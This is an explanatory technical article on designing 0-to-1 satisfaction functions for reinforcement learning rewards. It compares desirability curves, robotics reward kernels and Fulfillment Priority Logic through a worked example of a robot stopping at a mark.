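# Scoring a single objective from 0 to 1 so that an AI's reward matches human ratings

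## What it means to score one objective from 0 to 1

In reinforcement learning, a satisfaction function takes an outcome on one objective, such as stopping a robot at a mark or answering a question helpfully, and returns a satisfaction score from 0 (failed) to 1 (fully met). Scores in between should match how well people think the outcome met the objective. Training pushes a system towards whatever scores highly, so errors in the score cause errors in its behaviour.

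### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. At each time step, the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but over many episodes it learns a sensible policy because that policy collects more reward.

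Training does not maximise the reward of a single step. It maximises the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode of $T$ steps:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto explains that only the immediate reward counts at $\gamma = 0$, and that the system becomes more far-sighted as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

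Most tasks involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. Training therefore maximises the expected return, which is the average return over all possible runs, weighted by their probability. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an optimal policy as one that maximises this average, and assumes that the reward stays between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. A satisfaction score meets this assumption because it is defined to lie between 0 and 1.

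The set-up is simpler for language models. The prompt serves as the state, the whole answer counts as one action, and, as Lambert notes, each answer usually gets one reward, with no discounting. A reward model, a network trained on human judgements, computes that reward.

### Why a raw measurement is not enough

Designers can usually find a measurement to use as reward, such as a robot's distance from its target in metres or its motors' energy use in joules. But how well a given value meets the objective depends on what people wanted. Stopping half a metre from the target is fine for a cargo drone landing in a field, but useless for a robot arm that must plug in a charging cable. Likewise, forty joules may be efficient for one job and wasteful for another.

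A reward model's output starts from human judgement, but it has no fixed minimum or maximum, and no zero that holds from one prompt to the next. The usual method fits the reward model to pairwise choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Because only the difference matters, adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

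Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result about preferences between whole language models. Two reward functions express the same preferences exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\,r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0,$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. The constant $b$ can be different for every prompt. A reward of 3.2 for an explanation of tax law and a reward of 3.2 for a poem therefore need not mean that the two are equally good, or that either is any good at all. Training can live with this, because a policy does not choose its prompts, and a constant added to every answer leaves the best answer where it was. Anyone who wants to read the number as a degree of success cannot.

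### The stopping robot

A small example makes the problem concrete. A robot must stop at a mark on the floor, and its error $e$ is the distance in metres between the mark and the place where it stops. Suppose people call an error of 0.1 m perfect, 0.5 m half satisfactory and 2 m a failure. (These numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment.)

The satisfaction function $s$ converts a distance in metres to a score, with $s(0.1) = 1$, $s(0.5) = 0.5$ and $s(2) = 0$. These three distances are anchors, outcomes whose scores people have agreed on. Anything closer than 0.1 m also scores 1, and anything farther than 2 m scores 0. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, call this kind of score "fulfillment" and interpret 0 and 1 the same way.

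### Ends, order, spacing and a common meaning

A satisfaction function has to meet four requirements. They accumulate, in that each one rules out functions that passed all the earlier ones.

Fixing the scores at the two ends is the weakest requirement, because it doesn't constrain the scores in between. A faulty function could return 1 for an error of 0.1 m and 0 for an error of 2 m, but still return 0.9 at 1.5 m and only 0.2 at 0.5 m, even though 1.5 m is the larger error.

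Requiring the correct order rules out that function, because a closer stop must score higher between the two ends. Infinitely many functions still have the right ends and the correct order, including the straight line $(2-e)/1.9$. That line gives the half-metre stop a score of 0.79, but people rated it half satisfactory.

Correct spacing means that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in how satisfied people are. In the example, going from 2 m to 0.5 m adds 0.5 to the score, and so does going from 0.5 m to 0.1 m. People should then regard these as equal improvements, although the first is a change of 1.5 m and the second only 0.4 m.

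The standard terms for the difference between order and spacing come from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), which classifies scales by which transformations of their numbers leave them intact. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness scale for minerals, carries only order, so any transformation that preserves order leaves it intact. An interval scale also carries the equality of differences, so only transformations of the form $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive leave it intact, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For the ordinal case, Narens (1981) also requires the transformed scale to keep the same range, which suits a bounded score.

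Squaring the robot's score is a transformation of that kind. It sends 1 to 1, 0 to 0 and 0.5 to 0.25. The original and squared scores are the same as ordinal scales but contradict each other as interval scales. On the original score, the last 0.4 m of accuracy adds as much as the 1.5 m before it, while on the squared score it adds three times as much (0.75 against 0.25).

Within one situation, the ends and spacing of the scale together determine every score. If $s$ and $as + b$ both equal 1 at 0.1 m and 0 at 2 m, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. However, a score of 0 need not mean no satisfaction, so it is meaningless to call one score twice another, as Stevens points out for ordinary temperature scales. A score of 0.8 is not twice as satisfactory as 0.4, although the difference in satisfaction between 0.4 and 0.8 is twice that between 0.6 and 0.8.

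Finally, the same score must mean the same thing across situations. Suppose the robot must also stop at a loading dock, where people call 0.02 m perfect and 0.2 m a failure. A designer can give the dock its own function with the right ends, order and spacing. But those properties only concern outcomes within a single situation, so they don't guarantee that 0.5 at the dock is as good a result as 0.5 on the open floor.

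Decision theorists face the same problem when they compare different people's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of two people who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations, with the same relative gaps. Scaling each person's preferences from 0 to 1 gives both people the same scores, even though Cardiff may be a dream come true for one and merely the least bad of three poor options for the other.

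The gap matters in practice because training adds up scores from many situations. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two language models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, a benefit of 100, while model B makes improvements worth 0.2 on each of the other two, so model A is far better overall. But if each prompt is rescaled separately so that its worse answer gets 0 and its better answer gets 1, model B scores 2 points and model A scores 1. Setting the ends of the scale separately for each situation can therefore destroy information needed to add scores across situations.

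### A safe stop against a gamble

The spacing between scores matters when several objectives or situations compete. It also matters for a single objective when chance affects the outcome, because training maximises the average score. With one objective and full control over where it stops, the robot will make the closest stop it can under any score that has the correct order.

Take two policies for the stopping robot. The cautious one brakes early and always stops 0.5 m from the mark. The bold one brakes late. With probability $p$ it stops 0.1 m away, and otherwise it skids to 2 m. The bold policy's average score is

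$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p,$$

and the cautious policy's average is simply the score of the half-metre stop. Training therefore favours the bold policy whenever $p$ is greater than $s(0.5)$, and the choice turns entirely on where the function places that one middling outcome.

| Score in use | Score of the half-metre stop | Winner if $p = 0.4$ | Winner if $p = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people's anchors | 0.50 | cautious | bold |
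| The same score, squared | 0.25 | bold | bold |
| Straight line in metres | 0.79 | cautious | cautious |

All three scores rank the three stops identically. Yet with the squared score and $p = 0.4$, training selects a policy that leaves the robot two metres off in six runs out of ten. With the straight line and $p = 0.7$, it rejects the policy with the higher average on the scale that matches the anchors. A reward of $-e$, in raw metres, leads to the same choices here as the straight line, because each is a linear transformation of the other between 0.1 m and 2 m. A designer who skips the satisfaction function and penalises distance directly has therefore still chosen a spacing, perhaps without noticing.

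*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same effect in a method that scores each run by its margin, which is how far the run is from violating a formal specification. Runs that violate the specification score 0 or less. Dividing a policy's average score by the highest attainable score gives a guaranteed minimum for its chance of success, but the actual chance can be much higher. In an invented example where the highest margin is 10, a policy that succeeds every time with a margin of 1 averages 1. A policy that succeeds with a margin of 10 in nine runs out of ten, and scores near 0 when it fails in the tenth, averages about 9. Training to maximize the average score therefore selects the second policy, even though it sometimes fails.

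Gambles can also be used to measure how good a middling outcome is. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed finding the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that a person thinks is equally good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's holiday example, someone who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam places Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. For the robot, we would ask people what value of $p$ makes them indifferent between the bold policy and a certain half-metre stop. If they answer 0.5, then the half-metre stop should score 0.5 for a system that maximises averages.

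Asking people how satisfactory a half-metre stop is, however, differs from asking which gamble they would swap it for. Someone might sincerely call the stop half satisfactory but refuse to gamble between a perfect stop and a two-metre skid unless the chance of perfection was at least 80 per cent, because the skid frightens them. A score of 0.5 then matches their rating, but an AI trained on it will take gambles they would turn down.

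The gamble method works only if a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that otherwise no set of scores can reproduce the person's choices between lotteries by averaging. One of these axioms, independence, requires that whatever two lotteries have in common make no difference to the choice between them. In a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, many people prefer a certain 2,400 dollars to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 dollars, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 33 per cent chance of 2,500 dollars to a 34 per cent chance of 2,400. No scores for the three sums of money reproduce both choices by averaging. Lambert, in his chapter on the nature of preferences, adds that people's preferences shift over time and with the way a screen displays the options,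 which the theorem leaves out. These are reasons to doubt that any single curve can capture human judgement perfectly, but the choice of curve is still just as important in a system that averages.

### Where the score gets its meaning

Researchers take the values between 0 and 1 from four different places.

- The designer draws the curve from knowledge of the task, and a score means what the designer intended by it.
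- People rate outcomes one at a time on a fixed scale, and a score stands for the average rating that such outcomes receive.
- People compare outcomes in pairs, and a score expresses how an outcome fares against others, for instance against a reference response that counts as good enough.
- A judge, usually a language model, applies a written criterion, and a score records how far the outcome meets it.

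## Curves drawn by the designer from thresholds

Someone who knows a task well can often say which outcome counts as perfect, which counts as a failure, and which falls about halfway. According to the first view, these judgments are enough to give a satisfaction score its meaning. The designer turns them into anchors, picks a curve that passes through the anchors, and uses it as the satisfaction function.

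The case for having the designer set the thresholds is strongest where physical facts determine the anchors. If a charging plug slides in with 2 mm of error and jams at 5 mm, an engineer can measure both thresholds on the hardware, whereas a hundred people rating videos of the robot arm could only estimate them. Choosing a few anchors also takes minutes, and anyone who dislikes the resulting score can point to the number they would change.

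Quality engineers have drawn scoring curves from thresholds since the 1960s. One of their formulas is mathematically the same as a reward that many walking robots now train on.

### Harrington's desirability function

Products often have to meet several specifications that pull against each other. Steuer (1999), in *Multi-Criteria-Optimisation and Desirability Indices*, gives the example of a pill that must dissolve well in water but hold together when dry. In 1965 Edwin C. Harrington proposed giving each property its own function, which converts the measurement to a "desirability" between 0 and 1. Desirability is his word for a satisfaction score. For a measurement $y$ with one good direction, he used

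$$d = \exp(-\exp(-(b_0 + b_1 y))),$$

where $b_1$ is positive if larger values are better and negative if smaller values are better. The curve is S-shaped and approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them.

To find $b_0$ and $b_1$, the designer names two values of $y$ and the score that each should get, as Trautmann and Weihs (2004), in *Pareto-Optimality and Desirability Indices*, explain. Taking logarithms twice turns the formula into

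$$-\ln(-\ln d) = b_0 + b_1 y,$$

so each anchor gives one linear equation, and two anchors settle both unknowns. RDocumentation's *harrington1*, the manual page for a program that does this calculation, uses the anchors 0.1 at $y=-2$ and 0.9 at $y=2$. Solving the equations gives $b_0 \approx 0.71$ and $b_1 \approx 0.77$. The point midway between the anchors then scores 0.61, because the curve isn't symmetric. A designer who typed in those two anchors never chose 0.61. It came with the formula.

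For properties that should hit a target, Harrington used a second formula. With a lower specification limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$ at equal distances from the target,

$$d = \exp(-|y'|^n), \qquad y' = \frac{2y-(U+L)}{U-L}.$$

The rescaled measurement $y'$ is 0 at the target and 1 or −1 at the limits, so the score is 1 at the target and $1/e$, about 0.37, at either limit, whatever the exponent $n$. The exponent changes the scores in between. Halfway from the target to a limit, the score is 0.61 with $n=1$ and 0.94 with $n=4$.

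Harrington also attached words to the numbers, which Steuer lists:

| Score | Harrington's grade |
|---|---|
| 1 | ultimate satisfaction, with no value in further improvement |
| 0.8 to 1 | excellent |
| 0.63 to 0.8 | good |
| 0.4 to 0.63 | acceptable, but poor |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | borderline |
| 0 to 0.3 | unacceptable |

These grades are an early attempt to give a score the same meaning for every property. A pill that scores 0.7 for both dissolving and durability should be "good" in both respects. The specification limits score 0.37, which is in the borderline band, and this makes sense because they mark the edge of what is acceptable. But the formula can't guarantee that the grades fit the products, so an engineer who has set anchors at 0.1 and 0.9 still has to look at some products that score 0.7 and judge whether they are good.

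### Derringer and Suich's power form

George Derringer and Ronald Suich published a more flexible family in 1980. By 2004 it was the one that practitioners used most, according to Trautmann and Weihs. When larger values are better, the designer names a lower limit $L$, below which the product is unacceptable, and a value $T$ that is high enough:

$$d = \begin{cases} 0 & y < L \\ \left(\dfrac{y-L}{T-L}\right)^{s} & L \le y \le T \\ 1 & y > T \end{cases}$$

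When smaller values are better, $T$ is a value that is low enough and $U$ is the upper limit:

$$d = \begin{cases} 1 & y < T \\ \left(\dfrac{U-y}{U-T}\right)^{s} & T \le y \le U \\ 0 & y > U \end{cases}$$

For a target, the score rises from 0 at $L$ to 1 at $T$ as in the first formula, then falls back to 0 at $U$ as in the second. The two sides may have different exponents, so overshooting can lower the score more than falling short.

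The robot that must stop at a mark is a smaller-is-better case with $T = 0.1$ m and $U = 2$ m. An exponent of 1 gives the straight line on which the half-metre stop scored 0.79. Exponents above 1 lower every score between 0 and 1, and exponents below 1 raise them.

An example from Derringer and Suich, worked through in NIST's *Multiple responses*, shows how much the exponent affects the score. The rubber compound for a tyre tread had to have a hardness between 60 and 75, with a target of 67.5, and both exponents were 1. The best compound had a predicted hardness of 69.26, which scores 0.76. The same compound would score 0.59 with an exponent of 2 and 0.87 with an exponent of one half.

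All four properties in that example had an exponent of 1. Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, also keeps the default exponents when he demonstrates his software on a chemical reaction. That may be reasonable for a demonstration, but an exponent of 1 is a substantive claim that each extra unit of hardness towards the target is worth as much as the last.

A satisfaction function should express how good a near miss is, not how much the whole objective matters, but the exponent is sometimes used for both. NIST describes it as setting how important it is to hit the target, and Kuhn recommends it for cases where one objective matters more than the others. Steuer reports a rule of thumb that doubling the exponent doubles the importance of a deviation, but doubts it. If an engineer raises the hardness exponent to 3 because hardness is important, the score of the 69.26 compound falls to 0.45,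 even if everyone still considers it a decent near miss. A weight on the whole objective would express the importance of hardness without changing how the near miss is scored.

### Thresholds in goal programming and fuzzy sets

In goal programming, a decision-maker sets a target for each objective, and a computer looks for the plan with the smallest total deviation from the targets. Adding raw deviations mixes units and treats every unit of deviation as equally bad. Martel and Aouni therefore replaced the deviation with a satisfaction function. *A Goal Programming Model with Satisfaction Function for Risk Management* (Maggis and La Torre, 2012) applies this approach to investment portfolios.

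The function has three thresholds. Up to the indifference threshold, the decision-maker doesn't mind the deviation and the score is 1. The score then falls until it reaches 0 at the dissatisfaction threshold. It stays at 0 up to the veto threshold, and beyond that the method rejects the plan altogether.

For the robot, the first two thresholds would be 0.1 m and 2 m. Suppose there is a glass door 3 m past the mark. A stop at 2.5 m scores 0 but is still allowed, since a good result on another objective might make up for it. A stop at 3.5 m rules out the plan. The 0-to-1 score is 0 for both stops, so the designer needs a separate rule for the door.

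Decision analysts can find an indifference threshold by starting with a tiny deviation and increasing it until the decision-maker no longer considers it negligible. *Proposal of a ranking methodology for plant threats in the EU* describes this procedure for PROMETHEE, a related method that compares options in pairs. For the robot, one could show someone a stop at 1 cm, then 2 cm, then 3 cm and so on, and note the first one they mind. This finds the upper end of the curve but gives no information about its middle.

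People may also give different answers. *Preference-Based Optimisation for Integrated Design and Group Decision-Making* (2026) handles this by keeping measurement and preference in separate functions. All stakeholders share the same measurement of the system's performance, but each chooses the reference intervals for their own preference function. A warehouse manager and an insurer could then agree that the robot stopped half a metre away but score it differently.

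The same curves appear in fuzzy set theory as membership functions. Things can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, and the set's membership function gives that degree. For example, "stops close to the mark" describes a fuzzy set whose membership function is a satisfaction function. In fuzzy goal programming, the shape of the function depends on the decision-maker's preference, according to *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026).

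Applied work often uses a straight line and computes its ends. *A bi-objective blood supply chain model* optimises each objective separately to find its best and worst values, and uses those as the ends. *Novel methods for selecting stock portfolio in conditions of uncertainty*, a case study of the Tehran stock exchange, takes its ends from the range of values that each objective can reach. Its first objective scores 1 at 5.4 or below and 0 at 13.38 or above, so 9.39 scores 0.5 without requiring anyone to judge whether that value is half satisfactory.

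This saves effort, but a score of 1 now means the best result available in this problem. If a slippery floor kept the robot from ever stopping closer than 0.8 m, a 0.8 m stop would score 1, although the people in the example would rate it below a half-satisfactory stop. Whitfill and Slocum found the same loss of information when they rescaled each prompt separately.

*Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions* (Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem, 2005) gives two rules for setting an S-shaped curve taken from the normal distribution. If a specialist can name two limits beyond which changes make no difference, those limits score about 0.023 and 0.977. With limits of 0.1 m and 2 m, the half-metre stop scores 0.88, far above the 0.5 that people gave it. If the specialist names no limits, the curve is set from the average and standard deviation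 of a small sample of trial outcomes. If outcomes are normally distributed, one that scores 0.84 is better than 84 per cent of the trials, but it could still be very bad if all the trials were.

### Scoring the average or averaging the scores

A curve that works well in a factory may still be too crude for reinforcement learning, which uses it differently. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem explain that quality engineers usually predict a product's average measurement and then apply the curve to that average. If only one property matters and smaller is better, any curve that keeps decreasing between its ends leads to the same choice, the product with the lowest average.

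Steuer instead proposed scoring each possible outcome first and then averaging the scores, as reinforcement learning does. Suppose the robot stops 0.1 m from the mark in half its runs and 0.9 m away in the other half. Its average error is 0.5 m, which scores 0.5. But on the power curve through that point, the two stops score 1 and 0.20, which average 0.60. Training would therefore reward this erratic robot more than one that always stops 0.5 m away. Whether people would agree depends on how good they think a 0.9 m stop is, and none of the anchors covers that distance.

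### The same device in reinforcement learning

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron, Muldal and colleagues, 2018) makes a threshold curve central to a widely used set of simulated control tasks. Its tolerance function returns 1 while a measurement lies within stated bounds. The designer controls how the score falls outside the bounds by setting a margin, which is a distance beyond the bounds, and a value at the margin, which is the score at that distance.

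To match the robot's anchors, the designer would set the bounds to 0 and 0.1 m, the margin to 0.4 m and the value at the margin to 0.5, so that the half-metre stop scores 0.5. The designer also chooses the curve's shape. With these settings, a 1 m stop scores 0.03 on the Gaussian shape, 0 on the linear shape and 0.31 on the reciprocal shape. If the designer doesn't specify a value at the margin, it defaults to 0.1, and the half-metre stop would score 0.1, nearly a failure.

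Each step in these tasks earns at most 1 and an episode normally lasts 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 on every task. This shared range makes results easy to plot together, but a return of 700 may not be equally satisfactory on two different tasks.

Researchers who train legged and humanoid robots mostly use the squared-exponential kernel

$$s(e) = \exp(-e^2/\sigma^2),$$

where $e$ is the error and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls. This is Harrington's two-sided function with $n = 2$ and specification limits at a distance $\sigma$ from the target.

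*DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel, Levine and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to imitate recorded human movements, with a separate kernel for each aspect of the movement. The kernel was $\exp(-40\,x)$ for the positions of hands and feet and $\exp(-10\,x)$ for the centre of mass, where $x$ is the summed squared error in square metres. An error of 13 cm in one hand halves the first score, and an error of 26 cm in the centre of mass halves the second. *Learning to Walk in Minutes* (Rudin, Hoeller, Reist and colleagues, 2021) rewarded a four-legged robot for matching a commanded velocity with $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, so an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37, which would be borderline on Harrington's scale.

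### Widths that change during training

A single width rarely suits a whole training run. With $\sigma = 0.2$ m, the stopping robot's early attempts at 1.5 m and 2 m both score practically 0, so the reward barely distinguishes the better attempt from the worse one. With $\sigma = 5$ m, the reward clearly separates those attempts, but stops at 0.1 m and 0.5 m both score about 0.99 or more.

*KungfuBot* (Xie, Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the width automatically while training a humanoid robot to perform martial arts and dance moves. The reward is $\exp(-x/\sigma)$, where $x$ is the tracking error, usually a mean squared error, and $\sigma$ is the width. In a simplified model of the training problem, the best $\sigma$ equals the average error that the best policy would still make. That error isn't known in advance, so the method keeps a running average of the current error and lowers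 $\sigma$ to it whenever the average drops below $\sigma$. The width can only shrink, which makes the reward stricter as the robot improves. In the paper's tests, each fixed width did well on some movements and worse on others, while the adaptive width stayed close to the best on all of them.

That is good evidence that adapting the width helps a robot learn, but it also leaves scores without a fixed meaning. Suppose the stopping robot trains on this reward with $x = e^2$, and its average squared error falls from 1 to 0.09 square metres. A stop with a half-metre error scores 0.78 at the start and 0.06 at the end, although people's opinion of it hasn't changed. A designer who wants both fast learning and a readable score can train on the shrinking curve and report results on a fixed one.

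### Three curves through one anchor

Suppose the designer keeps the curve fixed and trusts the half-metre anchor. Three common families of curves can all give the half-metre stop a score of exactly 0.5.

- The power form with ends at 0.1 m and 2 m needs $(1.5/1.9)^s = 0.5$, so $s = \ln 0.5 / \ln(1.5/1.9) \approx 2.93$.
- The squared-exponential kernel needs $\exp(-0.25/\sigma^2) = 0.5$, so $\sigma \approx 0.60$ m.
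- The plain exponential $\exp(-e/\lambda)$ needs $\lambda = 0.5/\ln 2 \approx 0.72$ m.

| Distance from the mark | Power form | Squared exponential | Plain exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 m | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 2 m | 0.00 | 0.00002 | 0.06 |

The plain exponential and the squared exponential both give a score of 0.5 at 0.5 m. Doubling the distance to 1 m squares that score on the plain exponential ($0.5^2 = 0.25$) and raises it to the fourth power on the squared exponential ($0.5^4 \approx 0.06$), so the plain exponential's score is four times as high.

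This can change what the robot learns. Suppose a cautious policy always stops at 1 m, while a bold one stops at 0.1 m in one run out of ten and at 2 m in the other nine. On the squared exponential, the bold policy averages 0.10 and the cautious one 0.06, so training selects a robot that fails nine times out of ten. The cautious policy scores higher on the power form (0.15 to 0.10) and on the plain exponential (0.25 to 0.14). If people regard a 1 m stop as worth more than a tenth of a perfect one, the squared exponential produces the worse robot even though its half-metre anchor is exactly right.

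### What a second anchor settles

One anchor between the ends leaves much of the curve undetermined. If a stop at 0.5 m scores 0.5, a stop at 2 m scores 0, and closer stops never score lower than farther ones, then a stop at 1 m can have any score from 0 to 0.5. Between two neighbouring anchors, any two correctly ordered curves that pass through both can differ by at most the difference between the anchors' scores. Another anchor is therefore most useful where that difference is large and where the system's outcomes are likely to fall.

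Suppose the designer asks people to rate the 1 m stop and they agree on 0.2. Curves can then differ by at most 0.3 between 0.5 m and 1 m, and by at most 0.2 between 1 m and 2 m. The designer can also test the curve families against this rating. The power form and the plain exponential are each off by 0.05, and the squared exponential is off by 0.14.

Harrington's two-sided function can pass through both anchors if the designer adjusts the exponent as well as the width. An exponent of about 1.22 and a width of about 0.68 m achieve this, giving scores of 0.91 at 0.1 m and 0.02 at 2 m. The power form can't fit both anchors with its ends at 0.1 m and 2 m, because the half-metre anchor requires an exponent of 2.93 and the one-metre anchor requires 2.51. With only one anchor, the designer could have found an exponent that fit and would not have seen that the power form was wrong.

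A badly placed second anchor helps much less. Suppose the designer sets 0.95 at 0.1 m and 0.5 at 0.5 m, and uses Harrington's one-sided function with a negative $b_1$. A 1 m stop then scores about 0.00000002. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem list a mirrored version for smaller-is-better properties, $1 - \exp(-\exp(-(a+be)))$, which gives the same stop 0.11 when fitted to the same anchors. The scores differ because neither anchor is beyond 0.5 m, so the choice of formula determines how the curve falls after that.

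Designers can also score an objective without choosing a family of curves. Kuhn's software includes a function that takes any list of anchors and joins them with straight lines. With only the original three anchors, it gives the 1 m stop 0.33, which differs from the earlier scores. If designers add an anchor of 0.2 at 1 m, the line passes through it, and they can add another anchor for each later disagreement.

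### When convenience picks the curve

A fair criticism of designer-drawn curves is that the choice of family often has little to do with anyone's satisfaction. JMP's *Construction of Desirability Functions* (2021), the help page of a statistics program, explains that the program avoids Derringer and Suich's formulas because they have kinks, which its optimisation algorithm doesn't always handle well. It instead uses smooth curves through three control points, and doesn't let the low and high points reach 0 or 1. Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem value their normal curve partly because it is differentiable, which they need for a theorem about the distribution of scores. Smoothness helps an algorithm, but it isn't evidence that a 1 m stop should score 0.06.

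The limits can be just as arbitrary. Stat-Ease's *Desirability Function*, a help page for another experiment-planning program, warns users against chasing a high score, because the value depends completely on how close the limits are to the actual optimum. If the robot's designer moved the failure point from 2 m to 4 m and kept a straight line, the score for the same half-metre stop would rise from 0.79 to 0.90.

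The best reply is that anyone can inspect all of these choices. The robot's complete satisfaction function fits on one line, and anyone can calculate the score it gives a 1 m stop, ask people whether they agree, and change the curve before training starts. A reward model with billions of parameters may match people's judgements better on average, but nobody can check it by reading a formula. This reply holds only if someone does the check and includes points other than the curve's own anchors, since the curve always fits at those.

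Inspection also requires a measurement to put on the horizontal axis. Distance from a mark and the hardness of rubber can both serve, but an objective such as "answer helpfully" has no obvious measurement. A designer could use the answer's length or the number of facts in it, but even a perfectly calibrated curve over the wrong measurement would reward long, unhelpful answers.

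## Rewards defined as degrees of fulfilment

In El Mabsout and colleagues' Fulfillment Priority Logic, the designer must convert the measurement for every objective, which might be in metres or joules, into a satisfaction score called a "fulfilment" before using it as a reward. The designer then writes a formula that combines these scores, and training maximises its value.

The proposal responds to a common frustration with designing rewards. The authors cite a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning experts designed rewards by trial and error, often by adjusting the weights in a sum of unlike quantities. If speed and energy use are each scored as a degree of fulfilment, a designer can compare 0.6 for one with 0.6 for the other. But as with the open floor and the loading dock, the two scores may not mean the same thing, even though they share a range.

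### From single steps to a whole run

A fulfilment describes one time step, while training maximises a return over many steps. The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If no reward exceeds 1, the Q-value can't exceed $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The authors multiply by $1-\gamma$ to bring it back to the original scale:

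$$FQ(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^t f_t\right]$$

Here $f_t$ is the fulfilment at step $t$. The weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ are positive and add up to 1, so FQ is a weighted average of the step scores. Each step score is between 0 and 1, so FQ is too. A policy that scores 0.6 at every step gets an FQ of 0.6.

The formula combines these long-run values instead of the step scores, so a robot can do badly on one objective for a moment if that helps it do better later.

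When a time limit cuts a run short, the paper's algorithm treats the last score as if it continued forever. When a run ends for any other reason, the observed value counts the missing steps as 0. This makes sense for a robot that has fallen over, but a robot that works perfectly for 100 steps and then finishes its job would get only $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$.

### Testing the scale first

El Mabsout and colleagues expect designers to define the fulfilment values first, test whether their intentions map well onto the scale from 0 to 1, and only then combine the objectives. They warn that badly distributed values will distort the priorities between objectives.

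Suppose the stopping robot halts half a metre from the mark and has a fulfilment of 0.6 for energy use. The strictest way of combining objectives takes the lower score as the total, so training improves the weaker objective. The stop scores 0.5 on the scale that matches people's anchors, so training improves the stopping. If only the scale changes, to the straight line in metres, the same stop scores 0.79, so training reduces energy use instead.

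The paper doesn't describe how to run this test or report running it. The requirement is also stricter than it first appears, because it applies to the FQ-values. Even if a designer's curve perfectly matches people's ratings of single moments, the designer still has to check that the discounted average over those moments matches people's ratings of the whole run.

### A score combined with itself

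To combine objectives, the logic uses the power mean

$$\mu_p = \left(\frac{a_1^p + a_2^p + \dots + a_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the scores to be combined.

The power mean of the objectives' scores, with exponent $p$, equals the ordinary average at $p=1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$. When all objectives must succeed together, the designer chooses a $p$ of 0 or less, so that a high score on one objective can't easily make up for a low score on another.

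The paper argues for this choice with an example. Suppose a designer accidentally lists the same objective twice, and it scores 0.7. The power mean of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7. The product rule, a common way to express "and" in fuzzy logic, gives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, and with ten copies it would give 0.03. The robot is performing no worse, so its degree of fulfilment should not fall.

This is a good argument against multiplying fulfilments, but not against fuzzy logic in general. Fuzzy logic's minimum rule also gives 0.7 here, and it is the limiting case of the paper's own operator. An earlier version of the paper criticised fuzzy logic as a whole, but the published version limits the criticism to the product rule. The argument also can't show that 0.7 was the right score. If the function returns 0.9 for an outcome that people consider half satisfactory, the power mean of 0.9 and 0.9 is still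 0.9.

The authors' formulas then reintroduce the square. For a task in which the system must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there, the formula squares the fulfilment for the angle before combining it with the fulfilment for low effort. For a robot arm that must reach a target, it squares the fulfilment for distance. The authors say they do this for emphasis. But an angle that scores 0.7 now enters the formula as 0.49, which can no longer be read as a rating of the angle. If both pendulum objectives score 0.7 and $p=0$, the total is $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.7} \approx 0.59$, which is lower than either score and is the same kind of drop the authors had objected to in the product rule.

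Weighting the angle score instead of squaring it would avoid this. The weighted geometric mean $F_{\text{angle}}^{2/3}F_{\text{effort}}^{1/3}$ ranks every pair of scores exactly as the squared formula does at $p=0$, but returns 0.7 when both scores are 0.7. El Mabsout and colleagues say that the pendulum would still end up upright without the square, but training would be slower. The square is therefore there to help training, much like an exponent that an engineer raises because a property is important.

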